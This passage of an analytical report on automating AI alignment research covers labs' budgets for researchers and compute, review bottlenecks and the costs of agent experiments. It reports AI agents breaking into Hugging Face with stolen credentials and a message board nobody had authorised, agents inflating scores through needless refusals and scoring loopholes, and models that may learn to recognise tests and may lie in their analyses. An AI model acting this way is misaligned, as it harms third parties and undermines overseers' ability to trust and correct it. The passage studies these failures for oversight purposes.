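| Chance of picking the better of two | Best of 8 proposals wins | Best of 128 proposals wins |
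|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 77% | 46% | 16% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% |

The 60% row corresponds to how often the best AI model matched researchers' preferences on clear-cut pairs in *TASTE*, and the 77% row to how often researchers agreed with one another on those pairs. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of being right, and a lab may be content with a good proposal rather than the best one. Still, a judge of this quality will usually miss the best idea in a large pool, while a reliable measurement, as in the bottom row, will usually find it.

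Better AI referees could change this. The AI referees rejected the agents' bad papers, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a referee that reliably recognised good research could be used to train agents to produce it. But their referees saw only bad papers, so they may reject everything. To find out, researchers could mix machine-written papers with good unpublished ones by people and see whether the referees can tell which are worth accepting.

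For now, the evidence favours the narrower claim that cheap trials can replace research taste where people can measure success. Agents can still take on a growing share of the work, because people can create new measures. For example, once researchers could provoke and grade blackmail, an agent could work on lowering its rate. But a bad measure can send hundreds of agents in the wrong direction. The August agents needed a rule written by people to stop them from raising their score through needless refusals. An experienced researcher's time is therefore probably better spent on the measure than on proposing methods for the agents to try.

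### Who can do each stage

The table assigns each stage of a project to people, agents or both, based on the evidence available in late 2026. "Both" means that agents can do much of the work but need a person to direct or correct it. The entries for choosing a question and deciding what to do with a result are based on what labs currently do, since neither Kirgis and colleagues nor the two Anthropic experiments tested agents on those decisions.

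| Stage | Who | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People set priorities at OpenAI, and people chose the problems in all three experiments |
| Proposing first ideas | Agents | The agents' early hypotheses resembled the experts' own, and human starting ideas gave the August agents no advantage |
| Inventing the measure | People | An agent chose a circular word count in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and people designed the August tests |
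| Designing the experiment | Both | Agents designed useful tests when they had a score, but relied on small or artificial datasets without one |
| Writing and repairing code | Agents | The agents did all the engineering in both shadow evaluations, and demand for human technical support fell at OpenAI |
| Running experiments | Agents | Agents ran hundreds of experiments, though they managed their time and money badly |
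| Abandoning a failing approach | People | Neither agent started again after repeated rejections by its own referee |
| Checking for factual errors | Both | The main agents caught five false reports by their helpers, but people had told them to look |
| Interpreting the result | People | An agent concluded from a few failed attempts that success was impossible |
| Writing the paper | Both | Agents wrote complete papers, but reviewers found them hard to follow even after a requested rewrite |
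| Deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy | People | People make these decisions at OpenAI |

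## How should a lab divide its budget between researchers and compute?

A lab that wants more alignment research can pay for researchers, for agents, for experiments, or for people to check the results. What it gets for its money depends on whether these inputs are substitutes, meaning more of one can make up for less of another, or complements, meaning neither is much use alone. Taxis and drivers are complements, because a firm with one driver gains almost nothing from a second car. In alignment research, an agent that writes the code for an audit substitutes for a programmer, and the chips that run the audit complement whoever designs it.

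### A formula for combining people and compute

Economists often describe such combinations with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. A common one is

R = [a*L*^*r* + (1 − a)*C*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *R* is research output, *L* is researchers' labour and *C* is compute. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of labour, and *r* reflects how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). It is the percentage by which a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, so an elasticity of 2 means a 2% rise. The inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*).

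Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, and a lab that starts with one unit of each raises compute tenfold without hiring anyone. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times what it was. Even unlimited compute would only remove the second term in the denominator, so output could at most double.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Gain from 10% more researchers, once compute is up tenfold |
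|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2.4% |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in compute gives the lab almost all the benefit that compute alone can provide, and hiring becomes very valuable. If the elasticity is 2, the lab could keep benefiting from more compute for a long time.

The formula has a single term for compute, *C*, but a lab uses two kinds, which combine with labour differently. Inference compute can replace some of researchers' work, while experiment compute probably complements both researchers and agents, so an estimate for one kind doesn't apply to the other.

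### What economists have estimated

Research labour could be either a substitute for experiment compute or a complement to it. Researchers who think harder about which experiments to run may need fewer of them, which would make labour a substitute. But they eventually have to test their ideas on large models, and more thinking can't replace those tests, which would make labour a complement.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the labs' own choices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and assumed that AI did none of the research labour in those years. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they could see how far the labs shifted towards it. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

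Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of frontier models. A researcher with a new training method wants to test it on a model close in size to the lab's best, and an experiment of that size needs more compute every year. When they measured compute by the number of such experiments a lab could run, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

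Both results come from the same data, in which labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. The price of a unit of compute was falling relative to wages, so the labs seem to have been replacing labour with compute as it got cheaper. But if compute is priced by the frontier-sized experiment, its price was rising faster than wages, and the labs seem to have been paying more for it because their researchers could not do without it.

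The data are also limited. Headcounts cover whole companies, including sales staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. They concede that the result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

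Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings "inconclusive". Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, so this is also their view of their own work. The paper cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed 25% and 75%. Their method relies on changes over time, so a constant error would matter little, but nobody outside the labs knows whether the error is constant.

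A lab's spending offers another way to estimate how much each input adds to output. Suppose output doubles when every input doubles, and the lab has chosen its inputs to minimize costs. Then an input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in output from adding 1% more of that input. If researchers' pay makes up a third of the budget, roughly what one estimate suggests for developing a model, 10% more researchers should raise output by about 3%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on inference for research. Inference's share of spending is probably changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

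Better models also raise the value of each dollar of inference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises about 9% for each point on Epoch AI's capability index. They derived this from Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive, a figure the researchers consider too high. They calculate that if the gain reached about 15% per point, AI progress would begin to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Even at 9%, the right budget may change from one generation of models to the next.

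### When agents stop being substitutes

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the choice between researchers and agents. In the model, research consists of many tasks, and agents can do only some of them. Tadepalli uses a baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The baseline comes from an existing model of AI and economic growth, not from measurements of AI labs.

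If agents can do a share *s* of the tasks and the lab has unlimited inference compute, its output can rise at most by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

If agents can do 80% of the tasks, that ceiling is 5 at an elasticity of zero, 62 at 0.61, and about 13,000 at 0.83. This range is too wide to be useful for setting a budget. Tadepalli's model also omits experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop a lab long before it reached the higher ceilings.

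The model is more helpful for showing how the answer changes as a lab adds agents. Suppose a lab has 40 researchers and enough inference compute for agents to do the work of 60 more. Agents could do 80% of the tasks, but the lab has too few agents to cover them all, so researchers should keep doing some of them. At this point, an hour of agent work is worth the same as an equivalent hour of a researcher's work, so the lab should buy whichever is cheaper.

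Once agents supply more than four times as much work as the researchers, they can do all the tasks open to them, which are 80% of the total. Each further agent then adds less than the one before, because the remaining tasks need people. Treating agents as substitutes for staff may therefore make sense when a lab first starts using them, but not after it has been buying them for a few years.

### Why no estimate covers alignment research

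All of these estimates concern research that makes AI more capable, where economists can measure progress by how much less compute a lab needs to reach a given level of performance. Alignment research has no equivalent measure, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

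In Gan's scenario, the benefit of more compute depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising safety research from 5% of a lab's compute to all of it, a factor of 20, makes the lab learn only 2.74 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of compute, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × √20. If the second half grew in proportion to compute, the lab would learn 10.5 times as fast. Gan chose the numbers for illustration and had no data to estimate them from.

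A lab could try applying Whitfill and Wu's method to its own safety team, because the method needs only staff numbers, compute and prices. But the method assumes the team buys whatever mix of researchers and compute works best at market prices. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to request extra compute, and leadership routinely refused. The team's compute per researcher therefore reflected what leadership allowed, and is weak evidence of which mix would have produced the most research.

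An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute, though they admit this would be expensive. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers estimated how many staff their AI tools were worth was a rough version of this.

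Such answers would show which input is scarcer, which a lab needs to know for its next purchase, but they would be less useful for estimating the elasticity. In the formula above, a lab that starts with equal amounts of labour and compute and doubles its compute gains 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those gains apart. Asking about ten times the compute would distinguish the two elasticities much better, though managers would have less experience to draw on.

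### The steps that don't get faster

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in the 1960s that speeding up part of a program does little if the rest still runs at its old pace. Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents can do 80 days' work in a 100-day project 50 times faster, those 80 working days shrink to 1.6. The other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 days, which is 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could only make it 5 times faster. This fivefold limit is also Tadepalli's ceiling at an elasticity of zero, where doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another.

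Making the agents ten times faster again would save less than a day and a half, while having them take over five more days of the human work would save almost five days. That is another reason for experienced researchers to work on measures, which let agents take over such work.

Agents also have to wait for training runs. Suppose the 100 days consist of 40 days of coding and analysis, 40 days of waiting for models to train, and 20 days of human judgement. If agents do the coding and analysis 50 times faster, the project still takes 60.8 days. If the lab also buys enough chips to halve the wait, the project takes 40.8 days. A lab that bought only agents would save 39.2 days instead of 59.2, or about a third less.

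Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a lab can run several at once. Researchers can work on something else while a model trains, so these figures overstate how much time a busy lab loses to waiting. Running projects in parallel doesn't reduce the demand for human judgement, because every project needs it from the same few people.

### What the two automated experiments cost

If the two people in the April study worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours. The study doesn't give their pay, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that they paid human researchers $150 an hour for the August experiment. At that rate, the two people's time would have cost $16,800.

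Anthropic says the agents cost about $18,000, or $22 for each of their 800 hours. A similar sum therefore bought about seven times as many hours of agent work. The agents' advantage was slightly larger than this, because the $18,000 includes training models and the $16,800 does not.

An hour of agent time costs $22 and an hour of a researcher's time costs $150, so agent time is worth buying if it produces at least about 15% as much per hour. The April agents probably did better than that, since they reached about four times the human score in seven times the hours. But on a question without a score, like the two that Kirgis and colleagues set, agents can work for six days and produce a paper that experts reject, in which case the low hourly rate doesn't help.

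The $18,000 also leaves out the work of assembling the data, building the scoring server and closing the loopholes that agents found. Nobody has published how long this took. If two researchers needed four 40-hour weeks, their time would have cost $48,000, more than twice what the agents cost. If a lab used the same set-up for ten runs, the preparation would cost $4,800 per run. Agents are therefore better value for problems that a lab expects to return to.

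The August agents each cost about $4 an hour for inference alone, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Each of the roughly 150 methods they tried needed about half an hour on one GPU, which adds 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Scoring the methods would add somewhat more. A human researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200, more than the inference for the entire run.

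Checking the results could cost far more than producing them. If a researcher spent an hour on each of the 150 methods, the review would cost $22,500, about 23 times as much as the inference. A lab would more likely check only the highest-scoring few. An hour on each of the top five would cost $750, but the lab would have to trust the scores used to rank them.

For larger models, GPUs become the main expense. Twelve agents working on the 32-billion-parameter model used 96 H100s for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. The table again assumes that GPUs cost $3 an hour and agents $4 an hour.

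| Item | Hours and rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| April, two people | 112 at $150 | $16,800 |
| April, nine agents, including model training | 800 at about $22 | $18,000 |
| August, five agents, inference | 240 at $4 | $960 |
| August, GPUs for training small models | 75 at $3 | $225 |
| August, one hour of checking per method | 150 at $150 | $22,500 |
| Large model, twelve agents, inference | 2,016 at $4 | $8,064 |
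| Large model, GPUs | 16,128 at $3 | $48,384 |

In the two cases where the table lists inference separately, human checking can cost more than inference with small models, and experiment compute can cost more with a large model. A lab that budgets for agents using only the price of inference will badly underestimate what it needs.

### Getting more from the same compute

A lab can also pay people to find ways of using less compute. In a simple automated audit, agents independently try many scenarios to find one that provokes a particular behaviour. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) ran the attempts in waves instead. Before each wave, another agent read the previous attempts and suggested what to try next. For a behaviour that was hard to provoke, this cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2.

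Suppose each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success. A lab would need about 160 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one success, but the sequential method would reach the same chance with the compute of only 73 attempts. Slocum and colleagues tested the method on just one behaviour, so the reduction in compute may be larger or smaller for others.

A large compute budget can be a reason to hire researchers, because such an improvement saves more money at a lab that runs more audits. At $150 an hour, 1,000 hours of a researcher's time, or about half a year, cost $150,000. If the researcher uses those hours to find a method that cuts compute by a factor of 2.2, the savings cover that cost within a year at any lab that spends more than about $275,000 a year on audits of that kind.

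Inexpensive changes to how agents work together may also help. In the August experiment on sycophancy, agents that could read one another's results closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% for agents that could not. Removing the shared survey of earlier research lowered the result from 29% to 21%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, a shared forum costs very little compared with extra agents.

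### Where the next dollar should go

A lab gets the most from its budget when the last dollar it spends on researchers produces as much useful research as the last dollar it spends on compute. Labs can't calculate this for alignment, but they can usually see where work is delayed.

More agent time is the best purchase when a lab has problems that can be scored reliably, that need little compute for experiments, and that nobody is free to work on. Even at $22 an hour, agents can then try far more methods than people could for the same money. The lab has probably bought enough agent time when new agents mostly repeat what others have tried, or when agents spend much of their time waiting for chips.

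A lab should spend its money on experiments when agents and researchers are both waiting for chips, or when a method works on small models but nobody has tried it on a large one. The April agents' method made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4, and a lab that had spent everything on more agents would not have found that out.

A reviewer is a better investment than more compute when findings arrive faster than qualified people can check them. Anthropic suggests that evaluating results, rather than coming up with ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. In the August example, another $960 would pay for either a second run by five agents or a little over six hours of checking. If nobody has examined the best methods from the first run, the checking is worth more, because a second run would only add to a list the lab can't rely on.

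A lab has the strongest reason to hire a researcher when it is short of good questions or ways to measure success. More agents won't fix that shortage, and they may hide it by producing high scores on a poor measure. A lab can rent more chips and start more agents within days, but training a newcomer can take years, so it has to start hiring before its agents run out of good problems.

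## What happens when output outgrows the people who review it?

A team that checks research works like a queue. Suppose it can review 10 items a day, where an item might be a code change, an experiment or a paper. If five arrive each day, the reviewers are free half the time. Some items still have to wait, because several may arrive at once and some take much longer to check than others. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory about random arrivals and review times, the average time to clearance in days, including the review itself, is

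1/(reviews per day − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average time to clearance | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Grows by 2 a day |
| 40 | No stable average | Grows by 30 a day |

The delay rises slowly at first and then very fast. Going from 9 arrivals to 9.5 adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the delay. At 12 arrivals the team never catches up, and after 250 working days it has a backlog of 500 items.

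The last row shows what happens if agents raise output eightfold, from five items a day to 40. The team can then review only a quarter of them. To bring the delay back to 0.2 days, the lab would need to be able to review 45 items a day, 4.5 times its current capacity of 10. Few labs could hire and train that many qualified reviewers quickly.

### Five ways to respond

A lab that cannot add reviewers fast enough has five main options, and most labs will combine several.

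| Response | What happens at 40 items a day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every item waits its turn | The backlog keeps growing, and results come too late to affect decisions |
| Sampling | People read 10 items and pass the other 30 | One-off flaws usually get through |
| Shorter reviews | People read everything in a quarter of the time | Reviewers miss flaws that take time to find |
| Automated review | An AI system reads everything, and people read what it flags | People never see what the system misses, and it may make the same mistakes as the agents |
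| Limits on output | Agents submit no more than people can check | The lab gives up work it could have had |

Sampling is much better at finding repeated flaws than isolated ones. If reviewers read a random quarter of the items, they have a 25% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs in only one item. If a flaw occurs in ten items, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

Isolated flaws can still add up quickly. Suppose 5% of items have a serious flaw and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those. If there are five items a day and people read them all, one flawed item gets through every 20 days on average. If there are 40 a day and people read a quarter of them, 1.6 get through every day. Output has grown eightfold, while the number of missed flaws has grown 32-fold. Reviewers can do better by reading the riskiest items first, provided they can tell which those are.

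Limits on output can be strict but temporary, like Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments.

### Anthropic's code

The best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from software, because companies keep a record of each change and who approved it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company measured the eightfold increase in lines of code and calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. But a reviewer who reads every change still has to read all of those lines, whether or not they are useful.

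Anthropic says human code review has become "a new bottleneck". An automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the engineer can merge it. When the company ran this kind of review on past changes, it found the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

Catching a third of these bugs would be a real gain, since the original engineers had missed them all. But the other two-thirds would still have reached users, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. The test also covered only bugs that had caused an incident, so it is weak evidence about flaws nobody has noticed.

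Some staff at the labs have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that he had no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to read the first copy's output. He said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

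These are remarks by individuals, but Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, and people wrote fewer review comments per line. The comment rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

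| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| All pull requests (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (before = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

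The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had even more to read than the doubled load suggests.

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, even though the share with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests overall. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra pull requests were mostly approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

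Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. The number of reviewers grew by only half, over a somewhat longer period.

The thinner review did not obviously reduce quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85% over the period, a change that He and colleagues consider slight. A better measure is how often developers undid a merged change, known as a revert. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became slightly less common relative to pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

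He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and the data do not cover service incidents, undiscovered defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features, which could be a sign of declining quality. Without records of which bugs developers fixed, nobody can tell whether they were clearing up old faults or repairing the new code.

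### Hundreds of mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

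According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematics papers amid errors and questions"), OpenAI also published Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

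OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release in August. Quartz (2026) reported that Lean had verified every step of all ten results in that release, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The October release contained hundreds of results, and the share of main results with a Lean proof fell to 42%, from 100% in August.

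Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also corrected proofs, hypotheses and citations in 14 others. These 17 are a poor guide to the final error rate, because experts could have read only a small part of the collection by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that he also expected errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

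A person may need far longer to understand such a proof than a model needs to produce it. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* ("Seven hundred problems and one question") that Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. At that rate, working through one proof from each of the 372 families would take about 7,400 person-days, or 30 working years. Checking alone should be faster than rewriting, but Kogler and his colleague were already working as fast as they could.

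Bad writing makes the reviewers' job harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI has promised clearer papers in future releases and will fund workshops where mathematicians can examine the results.

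Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help reviewers, who need to know how often the model produces a convincing but false proof before they can decide how closely to read the rest.

Lean reduces the checking that people have to do, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one the paper claims to prove. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

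In late October, OpenAI announced another result, a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It is withholding the text while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This protects readers from a false result, but it leaves five people to check a proof that many other experts could be reading.

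### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

Reviewers may also have to work out what a large group of agents has done. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why the agents had acted as they did.

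Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the investigators and OpenAI decided what to examine. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the vulnerabilities the agents had used or mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like this is good at finding more of what investigators already know about, but it can miss agents that were doing something else.

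OpenAI later ran a broader search for any transcript that mentioned the message board's location followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. To find out how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The random sample was a useful check on the keyword searches because it did not depend on guessing the right words.

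They used another random sample, of 30 agent runs, to study how the agents had organised themselves. Nine of the runs had received assignments directly or indirectly from one leading agent. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Even if each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them. So the investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search the records and pick out passages for people to read. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

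Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how one of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a disguised change to a private Hugging Face repository, but did not make clear that this was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

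METR's model use for the investigation was worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI provided it free. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in August, the three investigators' time on site would have cost about $22,000, assuming eight-hour days. They could not have covered so much material in that time without AI. But the extra computing power produced more analysis than they could verify, and METR acknowledges that they had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement.

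### Automation bias

METR's investigators knew their agents were unreliable but deferred to them because they were short of time. People may also defer because they trust a machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may believe they have checked the work.

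Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They also cite Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because the people in charge lose skills they no longer use.

In more recent randomised experiments, reported by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding bugs, which are all skills a reviewer needs. But the experiments tested people learning something new, so they do not show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have.

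Studies of real code review are harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI agent closed without an explicit review. Developers with little stake in the codebase got these joint pull requests approved faster than core members did, but they waited longer than core members when no AI was involved. Maintainers may have trusted the AI too much, or the changes may have been easier.

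At the company that He and colleagues studied, a shortage of time is a better explanation for the rise in silent approvals than automation bias. AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than comparable changes by the same developer, and they drew about 9% more human comments, so reviewers do not seem to have been especially trusting of AI-written code. Some reviewers may also have relied on the AI reviewer to find the problems.

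Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to counter both problems. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. They must have a deep understanding of how the work was designed and carried out, and be familiar with the findings. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can.

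A team that fails an audit has to stop the audited work and any release that depends on it until it fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything. The auditors would examine only some of the work, but the audits would still limit output, because every team would have a reason not to accept more from its agents than it could explain.

As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no frontier lab has tried the proposal. Mosier's participants felt accountable, but an audit might not make people feel accountable if they see it as a formality. People can also fluently explain an experiment whose conclusion is wrong, so audits could not replace checking the results.

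### How alignment research differs from code

Much of alignment research is code, so the evidence from software applies to it directly. For example, agents can write tests for the programs that run audits. If agents produce several times as many of these programs, a lab should expect more silent approvals, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

The big difference is that when a software mistake gets through review, people can often see the failure. Success is often visible too. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Someone who had read none of the fixes could have seen from the error rate that they were working.

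A false result in alignment research may have no visible effect for a long time. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method has stopped a model from deceiving users, when the model has only become better at recognising tests. By the time the deception shows up outside tests, the lab may have used the method on several newer models. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws introduced during training may never come to light, and that correcting them is expensive because the lab has to retrain the model.

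This makes the reassuring figures from software a poor guide to alignment research. A lab could count the findings it later withdrew, as He and colleagues counted reverts. But a lab withdraws a finding only if somebody rechecks it. If reviewers had less time to recheck old work, withdrawals could fall while the number of false findings rose.

Mathematics, like alignment research, has few visible failures, but mathematicians can use Lean to check formal proofs. Alignment researchers have no similar tool for deciding whether a test measures deception, or whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

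The withdrawn manuscripts also show how one error can invalidate several results, a risk that is probably greater in alignment research. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers because two of them used the same construction. When agents test 150 training methods with one judge model, all 150 scores depend on that judge. If it grades too leniently, the results may be consistent and still be wrong.

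Human reviewers should therefore begin with the tests, judge models and datasets that many results share. An hour spent checking a shared judge model protects every score that depends on it, so it is more useful than an hour spent checking a single method. Next, reviewers should check the findings that would inform a decision to release a model. Automated tests and AI reviewers can handle more of the routine code, where mistakes are more likely to become visible.

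A lab can also estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting errors. Suppose it hides 20 known flaws in a batch of experiments and the reviewers find 12, or 60%. If they also find 30 real flaws, the batch probably contained about 50 real flaws, and about 20 remain. The estimate assumes real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be too optimistic for an error that nobody has thought of. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, "oversight red-teaming", in which a lab instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its usual safeguards detect the sabotage.

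## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

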